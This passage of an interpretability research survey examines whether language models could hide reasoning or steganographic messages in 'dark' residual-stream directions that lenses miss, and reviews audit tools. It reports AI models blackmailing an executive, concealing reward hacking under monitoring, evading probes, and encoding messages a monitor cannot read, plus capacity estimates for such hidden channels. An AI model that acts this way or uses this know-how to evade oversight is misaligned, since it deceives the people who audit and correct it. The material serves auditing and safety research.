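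### Unreported does not always mean unreportable

In the Spanish example, the language's name was in the J-space during every task, even those that did not depend on it. Tracking line length is a clearer case of processing outside the J-space. A model that continues text with fixed-width lines must track how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right point, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing any J-space count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line break.

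When the question asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. With this question, the same change to the J-space made it answer 65. The model had been using information outside the J-space that it could still report on request, once later layers had converted it to a different form. Anthropic describes representations outside the J-space as "less reportable", which is more accurate than "unreportable".

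Instructions affect the two kinds of content differently. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" appeared much more strongly in the lens, but a probe for the programming language, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved. Real Python code moved the probe strongly. The reverse also happened when a past-tense sentence strongly moved a probe for tense but left the word "past" far down the lens's list.

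Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what else lies outside the J-space. A sparse autoencoder breaks a state down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They projected each feature through the lens and checked whether its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. Excluding features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed this test at any layer.

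The features with the most diffuse scores mostly tracked syntax and formatting, such as the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. These features help a model process text but have no obvious one-word name.

The space outside the J-space may hold more than bookkeeping, since it also contained more than 90% of the variance of an ordinary concept vector. The part of a "soccer" vector outside the J-space could include related facts, grammatical information or parts of the concept that the lens fails to capture. But if it were mostly a missed part of the direction that drives reports, swapping it should have worked more than 5% of the time.

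### A decision the lens did not capture

An experiment on two smaller models produced nearly the opposite of Anthropic's swap results. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied what models do with suggested answers, such as when a calculator tool returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 and the correct answer is 127. They took a run in which the model adopted the suggested value and replaced parts of the model's state with the same parts from a run in which it did not. They did this at one position over a band of layers, using a sparse sum of 25 J-lens vectors to separate the J-space part of the state from the rest.

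| Part replaced | Llama-3.1-8B: suggested value adopted | Qwen3-8B: suggested value adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Whole state | 0 | 13 |
| J-space part | 28 | 25 |
| Everything else | 0 | 15 |

Replacing the J-space part left the results unchanged in both models. Replacing everything else reproduced the full effect in Llama and 83% of it in Qwen. These findings held with 5 to 200 J-lens vectors in the sum.

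Llama's statements did not match its decisions either. When asked before answering, it called the suggested value correct in 58 of 60 cases but then adopted it in only 28. None of the swaps changed the judgement it gave before answering. When asked after answering, its judgement tended to match the answer it had just given. After the whole-state swap, for instance, it adopted none of the suggestions and called all 60 incorrect.

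Several differences could reconcile this with Anthropic's findings. The task involved numbers, the category where Gurnee and colleagues' own swaps failed. Accepting a value already in the prompt may also be one of the automatic processes that bypass the J-space. Kawada and Kellis swapped each part without rescaling it, which favours the much longer remainder. Replacing a random subspace of matching dimension also had no effect, so swapping the J-space part may have had no effect partly because that part is small. Size does not fully explain the remainder's influence, though, because replacing its key direction with a random one of equal length removed most of the effect.

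Other methods can still read content outside the J-space. In Llama, a sum of 25 sparse autoencoder features per layer carried 75% of the swap's effect. The remainder also carried most of the effect, so the relevant information was not cleanly split between the two. Kawada and Kellis conclude that the clean separation is specific to the J-lens. An auditor who finds nothing relevant in the J-space should therefore try another decomposition before concluding that a decision has no readable cause.

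### What the lens misses

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens shows only "black", and other concepts may have no short name. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens, which averages the states just before a given word in many short passages. It recovered longer words more reliably than the J-lens, but it needs a word list in advance and sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Even a complete list of words would not show how the concepts relate, such as who is threatening whom.

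Averaging over texts also discards effects that depend on context. If a direction makes a token more likely in half of all texts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it affects every text. Averaging can make directions slightly inaccurate, too. This is a bigger problem for interventions than for readouts, since removing an inaccurate direction leaves part of the concept behind and may damage something else.

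The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Early states may contain little that the model could put into words, or the lens's average may poorly approximate a computation with so many layers still to come. Gurnee and colleagues could not determine which. They also could not interpret some readouts in the middle layers. A suggestive word in the lens is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test than as proof of what the model is doing.

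Results outside Anthropic are mixed. Several of the original experiments work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with the J-lens averaged over only 25 prompts. But the J-lens performs poorly on GPT-2. The logit lens ranked the model's predicted next token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting the J-lens on more text did not help. Leaving out the first positions of each text, where GPT-2 has massive activations, helped a good deal but not enough.

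Part of this failure is unsurprising, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token. They take this as a sign that it shows intermediate content rather than the output. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens did worse on GPT-2 even for tokens up to five positions ahead, which is a more serious problem because its average includes effects on later positions. These tests did not check for unspoken intermediate concepts, so they don't show whether GPT-2 has a J-space. Small models may have little reportable intermediate content.

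### How this relates to the dark subspace

A dark direction can be easy to read through the J-lens. Suppose W_U responds strongly to direction a and hardly at all to direction b, and that later layers, on average, preserve both directions and add two units of a for each unit of b. At the earlier layer, the logit lens shows almost nothing for b, while the J-lens gives it about twice the score of a. A dark signal can therefore be part of the J-space if later layers consistently turn it into the same word.

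Content can also be outside the J-space without being dark. A feature that slightly raises the scores of thousands of plural nouns may have a large total effect on the logits, but a sum of 25 J-lens vectors may fit it poorly.

Some content is probably missing from both readouts. In the last layer, J_ℓ is close to the identity, so the J-lens vectors are nearly the rows of W_U. A vector in a true null space is perpendicular to every row, so it has no J-space part in that layer. This is approximately true of the output of entropy neurons. It is not true of the wider 5% band, because Xu found that the directions that distinguish likely words are partly dark.

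The J-lens may also miss the dark information that models use to copy text. One possible example is the previous-token labels that induction heads rely on. A label for "Mr" makes "Smith" more likely in one text and "Jones" in another, so averaging over many texts would spread its effect across too many names for any one to stand out. This would explain how dark content could be essential for copying without appearing in the J-space, but it remains a conjecture.

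No one appears to have measured the overlap between the dark subspace and the J-space. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B would suit this measurement because researchers have already run both dark swaps and J-lens swaps on them. Researchers could first compute what fraction of the squared length of each state's J-space part lies in the 205 darkest directions at each layer. If the two spaces had no special relationship, this fraction would be about 5%. Repeating the copying test while swapping only the dark content outside the J-space would then show whether the model uses information that neither lens reads well.

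## Whether hidden or steganographic computation could run there

Dark directions carry information that models use, and the Jacobian lens may also miss some of it. For hidden reasoning to happen there, a model's layers would also have to process that information and use the result.

### Storage, hidden computation and steganography

Suppose a prompt contains the number 4417, and the model's answer should depend on whether the number is odd.

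| | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A state holds information that something could recover from it | The state differs between 4417 and 4418 |
| Hidden computation | The model works towards its output in steps that its text does not show | A later layer works out that 4417 is odd, and the answer changes |
| Steganography | An innocent-looking carrier holds information that the intended reader can use and an observer cannot | The model writes "glad" instead of "happy" to tell another copy of itself that the number is odd |

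Storage alone does not show that the model uses the number. Hidden computation is common and mostly harmless. For example, a model that answers a hard question in one word has done all the work internally, but not in order to conceal it.

"Computation in the dark subspace" is shorthand for attention and MLP blocks reading from dark directions and writing their results back there, since the residual stream itself does no processing.

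### Defining steganography by who can use the message

Under the traditional definition of steganography, a message is well hidden if no statistical test can distinguish it from innocent ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for a model's written reasoning, because collecting innocent examples would require already knowing which ones hide something.

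They compare what different readers can do with the message instead. A sender writes a message Z. A receiver knows the code, and a sentinel of similar ability does not. Both attempt the same task with and without Z. The usable information in Z is the improvement in the best score U that a reader can reach:

I = U(with Z) − U(without Z)

The steganographic gap Δ is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap:

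Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.75.

Current models have little steganographic ability, so Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes that they created or trained models to use. One model tracked coin flips by writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its normalised gap was 0.92 against a sentinel with no information about the code words, 0.29 against one with information about only "Sun" and "Moon", and about zero against an identical copy. In a related test, the gap narrowed when the sentinel had more time to reason, because it worked out the code more often.

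The gap also depends on the task. A cipher that scrambled the letters but not the digits in a piece of mathematical reasoning hid almost nothing from a monitor used to detect the answer, but a great deal from one used to detect remarks about being tested.

Anwar and colleagues studied text, but the definition also suits internal states, with the dark component as the message, the later layers as the receiver and the auditor's tool as the sentinel. An auditor with the model's weights can meet the practical conditions of replaying the message, testing the response safely and seeing an effect soon enough to measure it.

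The sentinel should be about as capable as the receiver, but a logit lens is a single matrix and the receiver may be twenty layers of a transformer. A gap between them could simply mean that the lens decodes poorly, as it does for many early states with no hidden content. A gap that remained against a strong trained decoder would be better evidence of a private code.

### What the model's parts would have to do

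Hidden computation in dark directions requires blocks that write to those directions. Cancedda found such blocks in Llama 2, although the clearest example writes the fixed vector responsible for the attention sink.

Hidden computation also needs later blocks to read the same dark directions that earlier blocks write to. A block could write along one dark direction while later blocks read only others. Cancedda's analysis of the weights does not rule this out, because it does not match particular blocks that write to the dark subspace with particular blocks that read from it.

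The signal must then remain large enough to read after normalisation. RMSNorm divides the whole state by one number, so only its learned weights can change the ratio of dark to visible content. But the state usually grows from layer to layer. If a signal's length stays at 2 while the state's length grows from 20 to 200, the signal falls from 10% of the state's length to 1%, and a later block needs weights ten times as large to respond equally strongly. A massive activation at the same token would shrink the normalised signal much further.

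Finally, the result has to reach the output. A later MLP can convert it into something the unembedding reads strongly, or attention can carry it to a later token where an MLP does so.

Copying in Qwen3-8B appears to meet all these conditions, because Kuleshova and colleagues almost eliminated it by swapping dark components. But copying is a form of lookup. In a longer hidden computation, one block would write an intermediate result to dark directions, a second would read it and write a new result there, and so on. No published experiment has traced such a chain.

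### How much could fit

Information theory gives a rough idea of how much the dark subspace could store. If random noise obscures a signal, one dimension can carry at most

C = ½ log₂(1 + SNR)

bits. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. Here the noise is everything else the blocks write along the same direction. At a ratio of 15, C is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, enough to distinguish four values. The 205 dark dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B could then carry 410 bits at each token position. One token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000, or 17 bits, so a single position could hold as much as 24 tokens.

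This is an upper illustration, not a measurement, because nobody has measured the signal-to-noise ratio. The result depends heavily on it:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits per dimension | Bits in 205 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 103 |
| 15 | 2 | 410 |
| 255 | 4 | 820 |

The formula also assumes that the model uses all 205 directions independently, with an ideal code and a decoder for it. A few neurons in a later layer probably couldn't implement that decoder. The model also already uses some of the space for copying and other work with the context.

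An experiment in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check. The researchers put one trainable vector in front of a frozen model and adjusted it until the model reproduced a given text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens at 99% accuracy. The model could have predicted some of that text without the vector, which supplied about 4,900 bits. In theory, its 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each could store 65,536 bits. At the measured rate of 1.2 bits per dimension, 205 dimensions would supply about 240 bits.

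This is the same order of magnitude as 410 bits, but the conditions were unusually favourable because an optimiser fitted each vector to one text and could use every direction, and the entire model decoded the result. Kuratov and colleagues note that trained encoders typically compress only about ten tokens into each vector without loss. Capacity also varied between models of similar size, from about 790 bits in Pythia-1.4B to 2,120 in Llama-3.2-1B.

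Capacity is weak evidence of whether a model would use dark directions, because the other 3,891 directions of Llama-3.1-8B could carry 7,782 bits at the same signal-to-noise ratio, 19 times as many as the dark ones. Hidden computation also may not need much capacity. A yes-or-no decision takes one bit and a two-digit number takes less than seven, so even the capacity in the first row of the table would be enough to hide something simple.

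### How many steps fit between two tokens

A model can store a lot at one position and still be unable to reason for long. Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. If layer 20 writes a result, layers 21 and above can read it at the same token or a later one, but layer 5 cannot. The result can pass through the early layers again only if the model outputs it as a token, which carries at most 17 bits.

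Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this limit into a number. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model must perform one after another between two points a person can interpret. For a transformer with L layers, width D and a text of T tokens, it grows in proportion to

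L (log T + log D)

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the number of operations performed in sequence, ranging from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Each operation is much smaller than a reasoning step, since adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 operations in sequence. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the largest model's bound, so extra tokens let a model do more work in parallel but hardly any more in sequence.

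Long plans may need more depth than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite results suggesting that shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems, however wide the circuits are. A model facing such a problem would have to write down some of its reasoning. An observer might still not understand the text, because the interpretability of tokens is an assumption built into the measure. A model that used words as a private code could continue a hidden computation through its own text.

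Other architectures relax the limit. In a recurrent network, the depth also grows with the number of tokens, and some experimental models feed their final state back in as the next input without choosing a token. A dark signal from a late layer could then reach the early layers directly. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes similar worries about recurrent depth, which means running a state through the same layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable.

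### Computation over filler tokens

The most detailed evidence of computation that doesn't appear in a model's text comes from *Reading Between the Dots*, a July 2026 study by Kaley Brauer and two colleagues. They asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to answer questions without writing out any reasoning. In some prompts they put filler, such as a row of dots or a count (1, 2, 3, ...), between the question and the answer. The filler was unrelated to the question, but it gave the model more token positions for computation.

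| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not given |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of an unnamed word | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | A chain of made-up variables | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

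Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. This is consistent with the model using filler positions to work on the question, since tokens cannot attend to anything after them. Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler it produced itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% when it counted to 25 before answering.

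Brauer's team then looked at how the models used the filler. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the final position normally put up to 16% of its attention on the question. With filler, it put 3 to 4% on the question and 13 to 18% on the filler. The filler tokens attended to the question and to one another, so information reached the answer through them.

When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still visible but the sum was missing, so the error was in the addition.

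The team tested whether the model used these values by taking two questions that added the same number to different facts. They replaced the first question's cache, the stored keys and values that later tokens attend to, with the second's at the filler positions. On average, the second question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the first question's predictions, and it became the model's output in 13% of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place and became the output in 6%.

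In sums of two facts, the first number was readable mainly at 12 positions. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93% of the full effect on the answer's rank, while transplanting the other 41 did little.

The team also tried to recover the values without already knowing them. They applied the logit lens to every filler position in the second half of the layers, subtracted the average over many questions, and summed the remaining scores. The correct values were among the top two candidates in 35 to 85% of examples, depending on the task and model. When they gave a second language model the top 50 candidates, but not the question, the best model they tried recovered 82 to 94%.

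The second language model relied partly on its own knowledge. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, the team replaced the correct numbers in the list with random ones, and the second model still named both numbers correctly 39% of the time, compared with 82% normally. It presumably inferred them from other words on the list, such as the names of elements. On the equations, where the list has no such clues, its own knowledge added almost nothing to the 82% recovery rate.

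### What the filler experiments reveal about dark directions

The unembedding could decode computation that left no trace in the text. At a row of dots, both models represented values such as "tungsten" and "74" in a form that W_U maps to words, though neither model needed to output them there. This is evidence against assuming that unwritten reasoning moves into dark directions.

However, the method cannot find anything that the unembedding matrix W_U does not read. The team also chose tasks whose intermediate steps have short names. An intention to deceive might not appear as one word, and a model that deliberately avoided the vocabulary directions would be even harder to decode.

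The transplants replaced everything stored at a position, so they do not show how much the model relied on dark content. When the lens decodes "74" at a dot, the model may be using that readable copy or a dark copy at the same position. Transplanting only the dark part would distinguish these two possibilities.

DeepSeek V3's work on the equations also resembled a single pass through the layers more than a written solution. Without filler, the steps appeared in successive layers at the final position, and with filler they appeared in the same layer order but spread over many positions. This fits the limit on serial depth, since filler allows more computation at each layer but adds no layers.

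Higher accuracy with filler does not prove that a model is reasoning at the filler positions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models with 10 worked examples in each prompt. Counting to 100 as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 72% to 82% but did not help Qwen3-235B. With other kinds of filler and no worked examples, Qwen did improve on multiplication, even when the filler was prevented from attending to anything before it. That filler could not have been working on the question, so the extra tokens must have helped some other way, perhaps by redistributing attention. The cache transplants are therefore stronger evidence of such reasoning than the gains in accuracy.

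Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model pursue a second goal. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the correct product was odd. Filler raised the model's success rate on those products from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering its accuracy on the others, but did not significantly improve results on two harder rules. The rule about odd products also requires less hidden work than it seems to, because a product is odd exactly when both factors end in an odd digit.

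### Reasons to expect it

Some models already process context through dark directions, so a new use of those directions could build on existing mechanisms. Storage is also ample, even if the 410-bit estimate is several times too high.

Training may also make written reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more without a chain of thought if they predict the next token better or have certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more capable.

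Commercial incentives also favour hidden reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues note that shorter outputs cost less to produce and that competitors cannot copy reasoning they cannot see. They also cite a study in which training against a monitor led models to conceal reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. If a developer penalises certain thoughts in the text but still rewards their results, a model can earn a higher reward by doing the same work outside the monitored text.

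This pressure doesn't favour dark directions in particular, because a model can escape a monitor that reads text by computing anywhere in its internal states. The insulation hypothesis, that models keep shared information away from the prediction they are forming, gives a more specific reason to use them. Under this hypothesis, dark storage would be a side effect of accurate prediction, without any tendency to conceal information.

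### Reasons to doubt it

Ordinary training does not reward a model for hiding information from a logit lens. The loss depends on the model's output, not on a lens reading at layer 20, so the model is not penalized for storing "74" in readable form. If developers used lens readings as a training signal, training would reward the model for avoiding the lens.

A new private channel may also be hard to learn. Suppose one block writes along a direction with strength a and a later block reads it with strength b. The effect on the output is proportional to ab, so the training update to a is proportional to b, and the update to b is proportional to a. If both strengths are 0.01, each update is a hundred times smaller than the update a would get if b were already 1. Training therefore favours directions that blocks already share.

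Many, but not all, shared directions are visible. At the start of training, every direction has small random weights, so dark directions have no clear disadvantage. In a trained model, some blocks already read from and write to dark directions. The argument is stronger against a private channel appearing late in training than against dark communication in general.

Experiments with reinforcement learning found little sign of spontaneous hiding in text. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B two mathematics problems at once and penalised it for mentioning the second while it worked on the first. The model wrote empty filler in its reasoning about the first problem rather than hiding useful notes there, and replacing that text with one random token did not hurt its accuracy on the second. Hiding did appear when the reward directly encouraged it. A model rewarded for misleading another model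 learned to state the correct answer, write "wait" or "however", and continue with false reasoning that it then ignored.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, also found that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. This makes deliberate encoding in text less likely for now, although OpenAI's later work suggests that training can increase that control. Neither result shows how well a model can control its internal states.

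Any hidden computation must change some token before it can affect anything outside the model. An auditor may therefore catch a harmful action, such as deleting a file, without understanding what led to it. But the final step can look innocent, as when a model reviewing another model's faulty code simply writes "approved".

The strength of this objection depends on the task. A hidden preference between two answers needs only one token and little depth, but a long scheme would have to adapt to events over thousands of tokens. A standard transformer could carry such a scheme forward only by recomputing it from the text and cached states or by writing parts of it in its output.

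### Known cases

Nobody has reported a model that developed hidden reasoning or steganography in dark directions on its own. This is weak reassurance, because the most common tools would miss such computation. Researchers have trained a model to carry a second message in its internal states while it writes ordinary text, but this doesn't show that models do so without being trained to.

The closest example to undirected hidden computation in dark directions is copying in Qwen3-8B, whose result appears openly in the text. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 can compute over filler tokens without special training, but the experimenters arranged the filler, and the logit lens recovered most of the values. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strangely worded chain of thought from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at a code.

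## How an audit can examine what the logit lens misses

An auditor who has a model's weights need not rely on the unembedding. The tools below are ordered roughly from tests that use few resources and cover the whole model to more resource-intensive ones that suit a few suspicious layers and tokens.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight survey | weights | how strongly each block can read and write dark directions | whether any text makes the block do so |
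| Dark share | states from many texts | the dark part of each state's length, by layer and token | what the dark part contains |
| Swap test | pairs of texts | how the output changes when dark parts trade places | information the model also keeps elsewhere |
| Attention-causal search | one head and two tokens | the few directions that make the head attend | what the head copies |
| Probe | states with labels | a score for one property | properties nobody labelled |
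| Sparse autoencoder | states | a short list of active features and an error | whatever ends up in the error |
| Natural language autoencoder | one state | a few paragraphs of English | content too faint or too hard to put into words |

### Weights, states and swaps

A weight survey like Cancedda's needs a baseline, because a block with large weights responds strongly to every direction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens vectors with random directions. For attention heads, they also compared them with a randomly rotated copy of the vectors, which keeps the angles between them. An auditor could make the same comparisons for the 205 dark directions of a 4,096-wide model.

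A signal needs both a writer and a reader, so the survey should match them. If one block writes with the matrix W_out and a later block reads with W_in, the part of their connection that runs through the dark subspace is

q = ‖W_in P W_out‖ / ‖W_in W_out‖

Here P is the projection onto the dark subspace, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two matrices with no special relation to the dark subspace, q is about 0.22, so a pair with a q of 0.8 is worth examining. Even a strong connection may go unused, or may mostly carry the fixed vector that produces the attention sink.

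The next step is to map the dark share by layer and token against its random baseline, which is also 0.22 for this width. The map should leave out the first token and report any near-zero directions separately. It also helps to split the dark part into its average over many texts and the deviation from that average:

Ph = μ + δ

Only δ can give later layers information about the text.

Swap tests then show whether the model uses δ. The loss-matched control of Kuleshova and colleagues helps separate a specific effect from general damage. An auditor should also match the lengths of the exchanged parts and leave the answer position alone. A swap will still miss a message if both texts contain it or if a second copy exists in visible directions.

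### Finding what makes a head attend

A swap covers all 205 directions at once. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for the few directions that make a particular head attend from one token to another. They multiply the head's query and key matrices together and take the singular value decomposition of the product. This splits the score between the current token d and an earlier token s into a sum:

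score(d, s) = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

The values σ_k and the vectors u_k and v_k belong to the head, not to W_U. Franco and Crovella then subtract the average score of the other tokens to get the relative attention:

c = score(d, s) − average of score(d, j) over the other tokens j

If s receives more than an equal share of the attention, c is positive. The method keeps the smallest set of terms that adds up to at least c. If c is 4.5 and the terms are 3.2, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.4, it keeps the first two, which add up to 4.6. Each state is a sum of block outputs, so the same calculation can divide c among the earlier blocks and find the smallest set of them that accounts for it.

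The search needs no second text and no patching. It consistently found subspaces with very few dimensions. Intervening on these subspaces affected the model's performance, even though the states before and after the intervention were almost identical by cosine similarity. Some of the signals in these subspaces controlled attention sinks in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B.

The method does not use W_U, but an auditor could project the vectors it finds onto the dark subspace. In Qwen3-8B, this could show whether heads that copy text find their targets through labels in that subspace.

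### Probes and unused information

An auditor can look for a particular kind of dark content by training a probe on the 205 dark coordinates and comparing it with probes trained on 205 random directions. A linear probe with 205 inputs can usually fit any labelling of 206 texts, so the auditor has to test the probe on new texts and repeat the training with shuffled labels.

A probe that passes these checks may still have found information the model never uses. Suppose a model reads a letter dated Tuesday. The weekday may remain in later states because no block erases it. A probe would read it accurately, but replacing "Tuesday" with "Friday" in those states would not change the model's reply. After a probe succeeds, an auditor should therefore swap the value along the probe's direction and check whether the reply changes.

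Researchers can also train models to evade activation probes, as McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues showed in *Neural Chameleons* (2025).

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders need no labels in advance. They rebuild each state x from a few learned features:

x = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + e

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is its strength, b is a fixed offset and e is the error. Training minimises the squared length of e and does not use W_U, so errors in dark and visible directions count equally. People or models then label each feature by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that fits one set of data may fail on another.

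*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies sparse autoencoder reconstruction error. It uses "dark matter" to mean whatever the autoencoder fails to explain, regardless of how strongly W_U reads it. Later work uses the term even more loosely, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists several different quantities that papers report under that name.

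Engels and colleagues tried to predict an autoencoder's error from the original state, using about 247,000 states per setting from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map explained 15 to 72% of the error vector's variance, depending on the autoencoder. Predictions of the error's squared length were better, typically explaining 70 to 95% of its variance. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

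The linearly predictable part of the error seems to contain features that the autoencoder has not yet learned, and it shrinks as autoencoders get wider. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as width increased at a fixed level of sparsity. New autoencoders trained on this part performed worse and produced less interpretable features. It still accounted for its proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions, so it was not just noise. If the trend continues, larger autoencoders will not recover the nonlinear part.

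An auditor should therefore examine the autoencoder's reconstruction error as well as its features. Measuring the share of the error that lies in dark directions would show whether the autoencoder neglects those directions in particular. Swapping only the errors between two texts would show whether the errors carry information the model uses.

Explained variance is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has captured everything important. A message of length 4 in a state of length 64 makes up only 0.4% of the squared length, so an autoencoder can drop it with little increase in reconstruction error. In *ReSAE* (2026), autoencoders that explained less variance preserved Pythia-1.4B's predictions better when their reconstructions replaced the states at several layers together.

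Removing a feature and steering with it can also give different results. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes five pairs of features stored in opposite directions. Removing the autoencoder's unit had no effect, but steering with the same unit had a strong and specific effect. An auditor who tested only by removal would have dismissed these features as irrelevant.

### Describing a state in English

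A natural language autoencoder describes a state in ordinary English instead of learned features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

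The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. If h is the original state, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average state, it is

FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Initial training on text summaries brought this fraction to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. But in some early runs without the training on summaries, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved.

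The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. General themes are more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The verbaliser also generates about 500 tokens for each state, so covering every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

In an auditing game, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal this aim. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden aim in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Reward models came up in the output of an autoencoder trained on a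 layer just before the middle of the model, but not in that of one trained two-thirds of the way through, which often named individual biases.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide better evidence that the method can reach content a model can't report, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better reading descriptions of its own states than reading the original text.

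Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make the tool worse for auditing. Results on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Training rewards whatever helps rebuild the state, which may not be what an auditor needs, so a faint dark message would be at the same disadvantage as in a sparse autoencoder.

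### The Jacobian lens as an audit tool

The Jacobian lens, which reads a state through the average effect of the later layers, has been tested more on misbehaving models than the other readouts of hidden content. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional".

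When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words suggesting a test, the model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The model's representation of the scenario as a test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs.

They also applied the lens to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave:

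- One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the response, but showed almost none of these words for a normal model.
- The other was a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, as in the auditing game. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was unrelated, while the logit lens showed neither word at the same positions.

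Gurnee and colleagues already knew what each model had learned, which made the relevant words easier to recognise. The deception words also appeared in the coding model after it was trained on documents about cheating but before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating, so they may partly reflect those documents rather than the model's intentions.

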